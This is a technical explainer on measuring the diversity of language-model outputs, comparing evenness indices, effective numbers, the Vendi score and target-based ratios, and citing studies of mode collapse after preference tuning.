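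A model can produce many different answers because many of them are wrong. Suppose a base model gives 100 different outputs, of which only 20 are usable. After tuning, all 100 outputs are usable and fall evenly into 25 categories. The score, entropy divided by ln 100, drops from 1 to 0.70, even though the number of different usable answers has risen from 20 to 25.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Alexander Shypula and colleagues measured variety among acceptable outputs. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe the input but leave open what the program should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result, and two valid programs were equivalent if they gave identical results on all the test inputs. Comparing results avoids exact matching of text and judgements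 by another language model.

By this measure, models tuned with reinforcement learning improved on SFT models by about 2.5 standard deviations. DPO models improved by only 0.4 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On creative writing, where a language model judged quality and similarity, both methods improved on SFT.

The gain in programming came from a higher number of valid programs. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more repetition from the preference-tuned models than from the SFT models. An analyst could therefore use the same outputs to report a gain in how much usable variety a user gets or a loss in how varied the usable answers are.

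The pairwise score treats two programs as different when one works and the other fails. If a model writes the same working program in 16 of 32 attempts and fails in the rest, it scores 0.52, while a model that writes that program every time scores 0. Part of the difference between two models' scores can therefore come from their error rates.

How useful a base model's variety is also depends on how the analyst prompts the model. Sorensen and colleagues created 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check, and took 100 outputs per task. The table shows the average number of different valid answers.

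| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When prompted with only a description, the base models gave valid outputs less than 20% of the time, which made much of their variety useless. With examples, they gave about twice as many distinct valid answers as the tuned models. Sorensen and colleagues counted any difference in text as a new answer, which may overstate the base models' diversity. But base models given examples also gave more distinct valid answers in a smaller test that used human judgements of validity and a classifier to detect duplicates.

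Tuning may remove good answers as well as errors, and the work of Karouzos and colleagues suggests that the proportion of each depends on the task. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) investigates the hypothesis that tuned models' responses are missing only low-quality information. A model may also settle on a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses to each mathematics question by their final answer, before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Entropy fell even on questions that the base model almost never got right. On hard questions, the trained model often concentrated on incorrect answers, which made an occasional correct answer less likely.

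Tuning can also shift variety from across responses to within each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* notes that tuned models tend to write longer responses, which may cover several views at once. If a base model recommends one of five destinations at random and its tuned version describes all five every time, the tuned version's entropy is 0, but each user sees more options.

### Variety within and across prompts

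Computing J separately for each prompt avoids hiding a collapse through pooling, but it can miss the opposite failure, in which a model gives the same mixture of answers to every prompt.

Suppose five prompts ask for a beach holiday, a ski trip, a city break, a safari and a cruise. For each prompt, one model recommends the same suitable trip every time. Another model picks at random from those five trips, regardless of the request.

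| Model | Average H per prompt | Difference between prompts | Pooled H | Pooled J (K = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed, suitable trip per prompt | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1 |
| Random trip, whatever the prompt | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 1 |

The third column is the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. The two models have the same pooled J. When J is calculated for each prompt and then averaged, it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, even though the second recommends a safari to somebody who asked for skiing.

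Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call the second model's failure "template collapse". They observed it while using reinforcement learning to train models on multi-step tasks. The models' written reasoning stayed varied on any one input but became much the same across inputs. To detect this, the researchers calculated how probable each piece of reasoning was under every prompt in a batch, then checked whether the probability was highest under the prompt that had produced it. If the reasoning didn't depend on the input, this would happen only 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts.

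Across the experiments, an estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy measures had weak negative correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. The models learned from task rewards rather than human preferences, so the study does not show how common template collapse is after preference tuning. However, the formula for J still allows for template collapse after any kind of training.

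### Models that give the same answers as each other

Scores for individual models don't measure the variety across a group of models. If ten models each choose equally among the same four names, every model has a J of 1, but asking all ten gives a user no more variety than asking one repeatedly. If each model always gives a single name that none of the others give, every model has an entropy of 0, but the group offers ten names.

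*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied both levels. It collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and used embeddings to measure the similarity between responses, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Within a single model, the average similarity of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a range of phone cases.

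These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of randomly paired responses, but those responses mostly answer different requests. In the current version of their paper, they describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculated a stricter baseline from the original responses. They paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the similarity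 comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. The paper described two clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When they had a language model label 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. In a new set of responses that each used a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%, and several rare alternatives made up the rest. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which could easily suggest two almost equally common metaphors. Entropy alone cannot distinguish those two cases, and neither can J calculated on a fixed list.

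No matched human responses exist for this test. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of them. People might also favour the river heavily, since it is an ancient metaphor for time.

One-word answers avoid the problem of judging similarity. For 14 of his categories, Parikh compared each model's most frequent answer with people's first answers. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When they name a condiment other than ketchup, it is mustard 91% of the time.

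He also measured how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of other models, using average surprisal in bits. Claude Fable 5 scored fairly high because it has stable preferences that other models don't share, such as one for gouda. WizardLM-2 scored high mostly because it sampled widely. At a requested temperature of 0, its score fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits, the lowest of any model. J computed within each model would make WizardLM-2 look varied and Claude Fable 5 look nearly collapsed, although only Claude Fable 5 consistently differs from the other models.

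Parikh then sampled 20 answers to each of 96 prompts from public checkpoints of three training pipelines. Each table cell gives the values for the base model, the SFT model and the DPO model.

| Model | Entropy of its own answers (bits) | Surprisal among the 105 models (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 → 1.35 → 1.15 | 5.88 → 2.44 → 2.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 → 1.87 → 1.49 | 5.82 → 3.74 → 3.36 |
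| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 → 2.93 → 2.88 | 8.69 → 5.62 → 5.75 |

These entropies are close to a direct test of J before and after preference tuning. If every prompt's list were the same length, DPO would lower the average fixed-list J by 15%, 20% and 2% in the three pipelines. The true falls are probably somewhat larger, because a sample of 20 answers underestimates entropy more when the answers are more varied. SFT had a bigger effect than DPO in all three pipelines, although part of that effect comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.

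In both OLMo models, DPO made the answers less varied and more like those of other models. In Tülu, it made them slightly less varied but also slightly less like those of other models, so neither quantity can be used to measure the other.

### A narrow default with the ability intact

Most studies of collapse measure what a model does when the prompt gives no hint of what the user wants. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes this "default collapse", a concentration on one perspective under neutral prompts, from "in-context steerability", the ability to take a specified perspective when instructed. A model that recommends meat dishes by default but switches when the user mentions being vegan has a narrow default and good steerability.

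Their experiments used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested each copy in three ways on new questions:

- With a neutral prompt, how often did it choose the side it had learned to favour?
- When told to answer from one side and then from the other, did it follow both instructions?
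- When asked which action matched each side, did it recognise both?

Under SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly every neutral question within a small part of the first pass through the training data. Steerability declined more slowly, and in Llama 3.1 it eventually came close to zero. An evenness score for the neutral answers would therefore approach 0 early and could barely fall further as steerability declined. DPO and RLHF also reduced both the diversity of neutral answers and steerability, and steerability fell more when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker.

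Most of the steering failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise which action matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then gave the collapsed Llama models a little extra training on the recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. J on the neutral prompts would have been low both before and after this extra training.

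The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained for a mixture of goals. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for a side they no longer chose in multiple-choice questions.

Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that ordinary tuned models lose steerability too. They gave models examples of a pattern, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and asked them to predict the next item. Instruction-tuned versions were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability with examples in the prompt, the tuned versions were worse in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

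High evenness does not guarantee steerability either. If a model splits its answers equally between two sides whatever the instruction, its J is 1 and its steerability is zero. A model can also have information that its repeated answers do not reflect. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o described survey results more accurately than it reproduced them.

Changing the prompt can recover some of the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without an instruction to avoid the obvious. The strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

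Parikh tried something similar with 44 models. They gave four different answers when asked for a fruit and twelve when asked for an unusual fruit. But durian and rambutan made up 78% of the unusual fruits, so most of the models had converged on two new answers.

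## What should be reported with the index, or instead of it?

An analyst should report J with at least the number of different answers, the effective number of answers, exp(H), and the share of the most common answer. All of these come from the same table of counts. Other measures are better than J for testing whether a model's answers match those of a particular group, or for measuring how varied a set of long texts is.

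### One measure for each question

In the table, p is an answer's share of the model's outputs, t is its share in a target distribution, and λ is a number calculated from the similarities between outputs.

| Question | Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many different answers remain? | Richness | S | Gives a one-off answer full weight, and grows with the sample |
| How many remain, allowing for their shares? | Effective number | exp(H) | Too low in small samples |
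| Do a few answers dominate? | Inverse Simpson index | 1 / Σ p² | Hardly changes when rare answers vanish |
| Does one answer dominate? | Largest share | max p | Ignores all the other answers |
| How far is the model from a known target? | Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(p − t) | Sampling error keeps it above 0 even for a perfect model |
| Does the model miss parts of the target? | KL divergence | Σ t ln(t/p) | Infinite if an answer in the target never appears |
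| How varied are outputs that differ by degree? | Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ ln λ) | Depends on the choice of similarity function |

The invented model that went from ten unequal answers to two equally common ones shows how the count-based measures behave.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | 10 | 2 |
| exp(H) | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Largest share | 30% | 50% |
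| Observed-category J | 0.85 | 1 |
| exp(H)/S | 0.70 | 1 |
| Kvålseth's index | 0.71 | 1 |

The measures in the first four rows all show the loss, while the three evenness indices rise to their maximum. Any index that equals 1 whenever the observed answers are equally common will also rise to its maximum in this case, so replacing J with another evenness index does not solve the problem of lost richness.

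Unlike these figures, total variation distance depends on which two answers remain after tuning. If the target is the model's distribution before tuning, the distance is 0.50 when the two most common answers remain and 0.97 when the two rarest do.

Relying on one measure is risky, even a sensible one. In the benchmark from *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a text generator called Periodic-400 had the highest single-token entropy, but its samples had completely collapsed according to Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the samples share. Another generator, Mirror-5000, scored well on both measures by repeating blocks of text within each sample.

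### The Vendi score

Sorting outputs into categories requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two of them are the same, but stories and essays usually differ by degree. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an effective number that uses the similarity of every pair of outputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a matrix with one row and one column per output, and enter the similarity of each pair, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
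2. Divide every entry by the number of outputs, n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it. With a suitable similarity function, the n eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, just as shares do.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues and take its exponential.

If outputs are either identical or have nothing in common, each group of identical outputs contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share, and the Vendi score equals exp(H). Suppose a model suggests Crete, Corfu and Chamonix, and the two islands have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to Chamonix. The eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.60, (1 − 0.8)/3 = 0.07 and 1/3 = 0.33, which give a score of 2.3. Treating the islands as completely different would give 3, and treating them as identical would give 1.9.

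*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers. The version of order 2 can be computed without eigenvalues, as n² divided by the sum of all the squared similarities. Here that is 9/4.28 ≈ 2.1.

Friedman and Dieng used the Vendi score to look for mode collapse in two GANs trained on images from 1,000 classes. Both GANs produced all 1,000 classes, so richness showed no loss. The effective number of classes was 921 for the first GAN, 949 for the second and 951 for the original images. The Vendi scores were 747, 867 and 944 respectively, so uneven class shares explain only part of the difference between the GANs and the original images. Unclear images may explain some of the rest, because the similarities depended on a classifier's class probabilities.

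Random noise gets a high Vendi score, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside the score. Small samples also make the score too low. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that, with one common similarity function, the score had not converged at the sample sizes researchers normally use, which are often below 10,000.

The score can also move in the wrong direction. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) set three requirements for a diversity measure. It should rise when any two items move further apart, rise when a new item replaces a duplicate, and change without jumps. No existing measure met all three. They built two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

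In one example, moving one of three points away from both others lowered the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. That example involves negative similarities, but *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) found the same fault with a similarity function that is never negative.

Average distance, the main measure in several studies of preference tuning, has a different fault. It can be higher for a less varied set. For 16 points in a square, Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that it reaches its maximum, 0.91, with four points at each corner, but is only 0.71 for a more varied arrangement that also fills the middle.

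Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for graph entropy, which computes an entropy from the distances between embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. They advise against average distance, which did about half as well on real sentences as on simulated data.

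No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a fall in the Vendi score cannot show whether ideas disappeared, became less evenly spread or became more alike. The results may not carry over to sets of 16 outputs, and each measure's performance changed with the embedding model.

### Comparing a model's variety with a target

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Kirill Skobelev, Eric Fithian and X. Y. Han ask whether a model is as varied as the people it should imitate. They start from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's by the target's:

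R = Σ p² / Σ t²

A ratio R of 1 means the model is as varied as the target. A higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower one means over-dispersion, or too much variety. A model with a ratio of 2 has half as many effective answers as the target, counted by the inverse Simpson index. In the ten-answer example, with the pre-tuning distribution as the target, R is 0.50/0.176 = 2.8.

Skobelev and colleagues estimate the collision probability of the human answers as the share of pairs of respondents who agree. Unlike plug-in entropy, this estimate is correct on average at any sample size, and it also works for a model's outputs. If a model is equally likely to give any of 100 answers, its collision probability is 1%, and on average 1% of the 120 pairs among 16 outputs match. But many such samples contain no match, which leaves the inverse undefined, so an analyst should average the estimate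 over many prompts before taking its inverse.

The survey experiment used 473 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey (WVS). Each of four small instruction-tuned models answered as a person of a given age, sex, education and so on. Skobelev and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from the model, which avoids sampling error. They compared these probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real people from the same group, then fine-tuned the models on respondents' answers. The table gives the median ratios.

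| Model | GSS, before | ANES, before | WVS, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.99–1.02 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |

A small amount of fine-tuning could move the ratio further from 1. On the GSS, the ratio for Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling again. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. It also stayed close to 1 when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with respondents held out of the training data.

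A model can have a ratio of 1 and still answer differently from people. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 2B was about as varied as people, but the median total variation distance from people's answers was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey. For a typical question, about a third or more of a model's answers would have had to change to match people's. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced the median distances to between 0.06 and 0.11.

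KL divergence fell as well. To keep it finite, Skobelev and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with a floor of 10⁻⁷, and the size of the result depends on that choice. If the model never gives an answer that has a 10% share in the target, that answer adds 1.4 nats with a floor of 10⁻⁷ and 1.2 nats with a floor of 10⁻⁶. The divergence still fell with floors ten times higher and lower.

The paper also proves that a model close enough to the target must have about the right variety. A collision depends on a pair of answers, so the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the total variation distance between pairs from the model and pairs from the target. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. The divergence for two independent answers is twice the divergence for one, so the factors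 cancel:

abs(Σ p² − Σ t²) ≤ √KL

The converse is false, as the results for Qwen3.5 2B show.

When training data are scarce, a model can be too varied or too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities. They found that random differences between training runs and the squared average error of the models can only raise the expected ratio. A third term can raise or lower it, depending on whether the errors add probability to tokens that are common in the target. Models that started from random weights were too varied after training on the smallest samples and too narrow after training on most of the larger ones.

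Whole programs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues compared their structure in the code experiment. They converted each program into a tree of its parts and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The models wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 contest problems, and the target was the human submissions that the contest judges had accepted. The median ratios were 1.04 and 1.64 for the Gemma models and 0.74 and 0.84 for the Qwen models. After fine-tuning on human solutions, the ratios were 0.97 for both Gemma models and 0.92 and 1.00 for the Qwen models.

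The Qwen models may not really have been more varied than the human programs before fine-tuning. The human programs all worked, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so errors may account for some of the difference. Only 13.5% of one Qwen model's outputs were valid Python before fine-tuning, and the models ran with different default settings.

All four models had already been instruction-tuned, so neither experiment can show whether preference tuning caused the initial collapse. The experiments show, however, that plain SFT on enough human answers can remove the collapse.

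### People or the base model as the reference

The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a base model gives five answers 20% of the time each. Its tuned version gives three of them, with shares of 60, 20 and 20%, and people give the same three with shares of 70, 20 and 10%. The sum of squared shares is 0.20 for the base model, 0.44 for the tuned model and 0.54 for people. Compared with the base model, the tuned model has a ratio of 0.44/0.20 = 2.2 and has collapsed. Compared with people, its ratio is 0.44/0.54 = 0.81, so it is slightly too varied. The base model is the right reference for measuring the effect of training, but a simulation of people should be compared with people.

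*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses base models as the reference for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, in four sizes per family. Each tuned model has the same architecture and pretraining data as its base model. When the models continued "Once upon a time", the tuned models' stories were much less varied in meaning. In most conditions, larger tuned models also produced less varied output than smaller ones.

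However, some of a base model's variety is not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 for OLMo 3's base model to about 2.6 for the finished models, but an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Comparing scores with the base model's counts the whole fall as a loss, even if part of it came from no longer producing bad stories.

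The gap was small among correct answers to checkable questions. The base model scored 1.7 and the finished models scored 1.3 to 1.6, but the base model gave fewer correct answers, which probably lowered its score.

A human reference depends on which humans the analyst chooses. People of the same age, country and education usually agree more than the whole population does, so a model that answers as a particular kind of person should be compared with similar people. Skobelev and colleagues matched their groups in this way but did not weight the respondents to represent the wider population.

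### Measuring variety with a base model's probabilities

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a measure that needs neither categories nor embeddings. They give a trusted base model a prompt followed by a set of responses, one after another, and record the probability it assigns to each. If the responses resemble each other, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. The score is

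D = 2^(−h) × a

where h is the average surprise of a response when the base model has seen only the prompt, and a is the surprise of the last response when it has also seen all the others. Both are in bits per byte, and a is an average over random orders of the responses. The factor 2^(−h) is close to 0 for random text, which would otherwise score highest because nothing makes it predictable.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on human-written sets of either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of one continuation. At best, its accuracy in distinguishing the two kinds of set was 85%, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings. They then applied it to ten responses per prompt from each training stage of OLMo 2 7B. On 150 general instructions, the average fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.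 SFT accounted for about three quarters of the fall and DPO for about a fifth.

The score depends on how predictable each response is as well as how varied the responses are. For responses that have nothing in common, a equals h, so D is h × 2^(−h), which is 0.50 at 1 bit per byte and 0.40 at 0.6 bits per byte. A model could therefore score lower after tuning just because its prose had become more conventional. In OLMo 2, the tuned models' surprise was below the base model's from the second response onwards, as we would expect if their responses had become more alike.

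The result also depends on the trusted model. With Qwen2.5-3B, a set of scrambled responses scored 0.29 and a coherent set with three kinds of response scored 0.19, though the coherent set should have scored higher. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on the human-written sets, but fixed it before scoring OLMo 2. They present it as a complement to embeddings.

### When fixed-list J is a good choice

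Fixed-list J has an exact meaning when the target is an equal split between K answers. The KL divergence of the model's shares from that target is

Σ p ln(p / (1/K)) = ln K − H

and dividing it by ln K gives 1 − J. It stays finite when answers are missing because the model and the target have swapped places compared with the formula in the table of measures. J is therefore a measure of fit to an equal split, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

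Fixed-list J is a good choice for closed questions if every model has the same list and the reference is uniform, as for a coin toss or a random pick from a menu. It can also work with a known but uneven reference. The analyst should then report the reference's own J and the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the reference, because very different distributions can have the same J. For open questions, where nobody can list the answers in advance, exp(H) or the Vendi score is a better main measure.

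Estève and colleagues found that papers on diversity rarely explain why they want it or why they chose their measure. They ask authors to state both, along with what they are counting and how they sort it. A study of J before and after preference tuning should report:

- why variety matters for these prompts, and whether the reference is an earlier training stage, human answers or a stated distribution
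- the model versions, prompts, chat template, decoding settings and number of outputs per prompt
- the rule for treating two outputs as the same, its error rate on each model's outputs, and the treatment of refusals
- the maximum (ln S, ln K or ln N), the length of any fixed list, and the score for a prompt with only one observed answer
- richness, exp(H) and the largest share for each model, with total variation distance if there is a target
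- the share of outputs that are correct or usable
- the estimated coverage, and an interval from resampling prompts
- the counts for every prompt, so that readers can compute any other measure themselves
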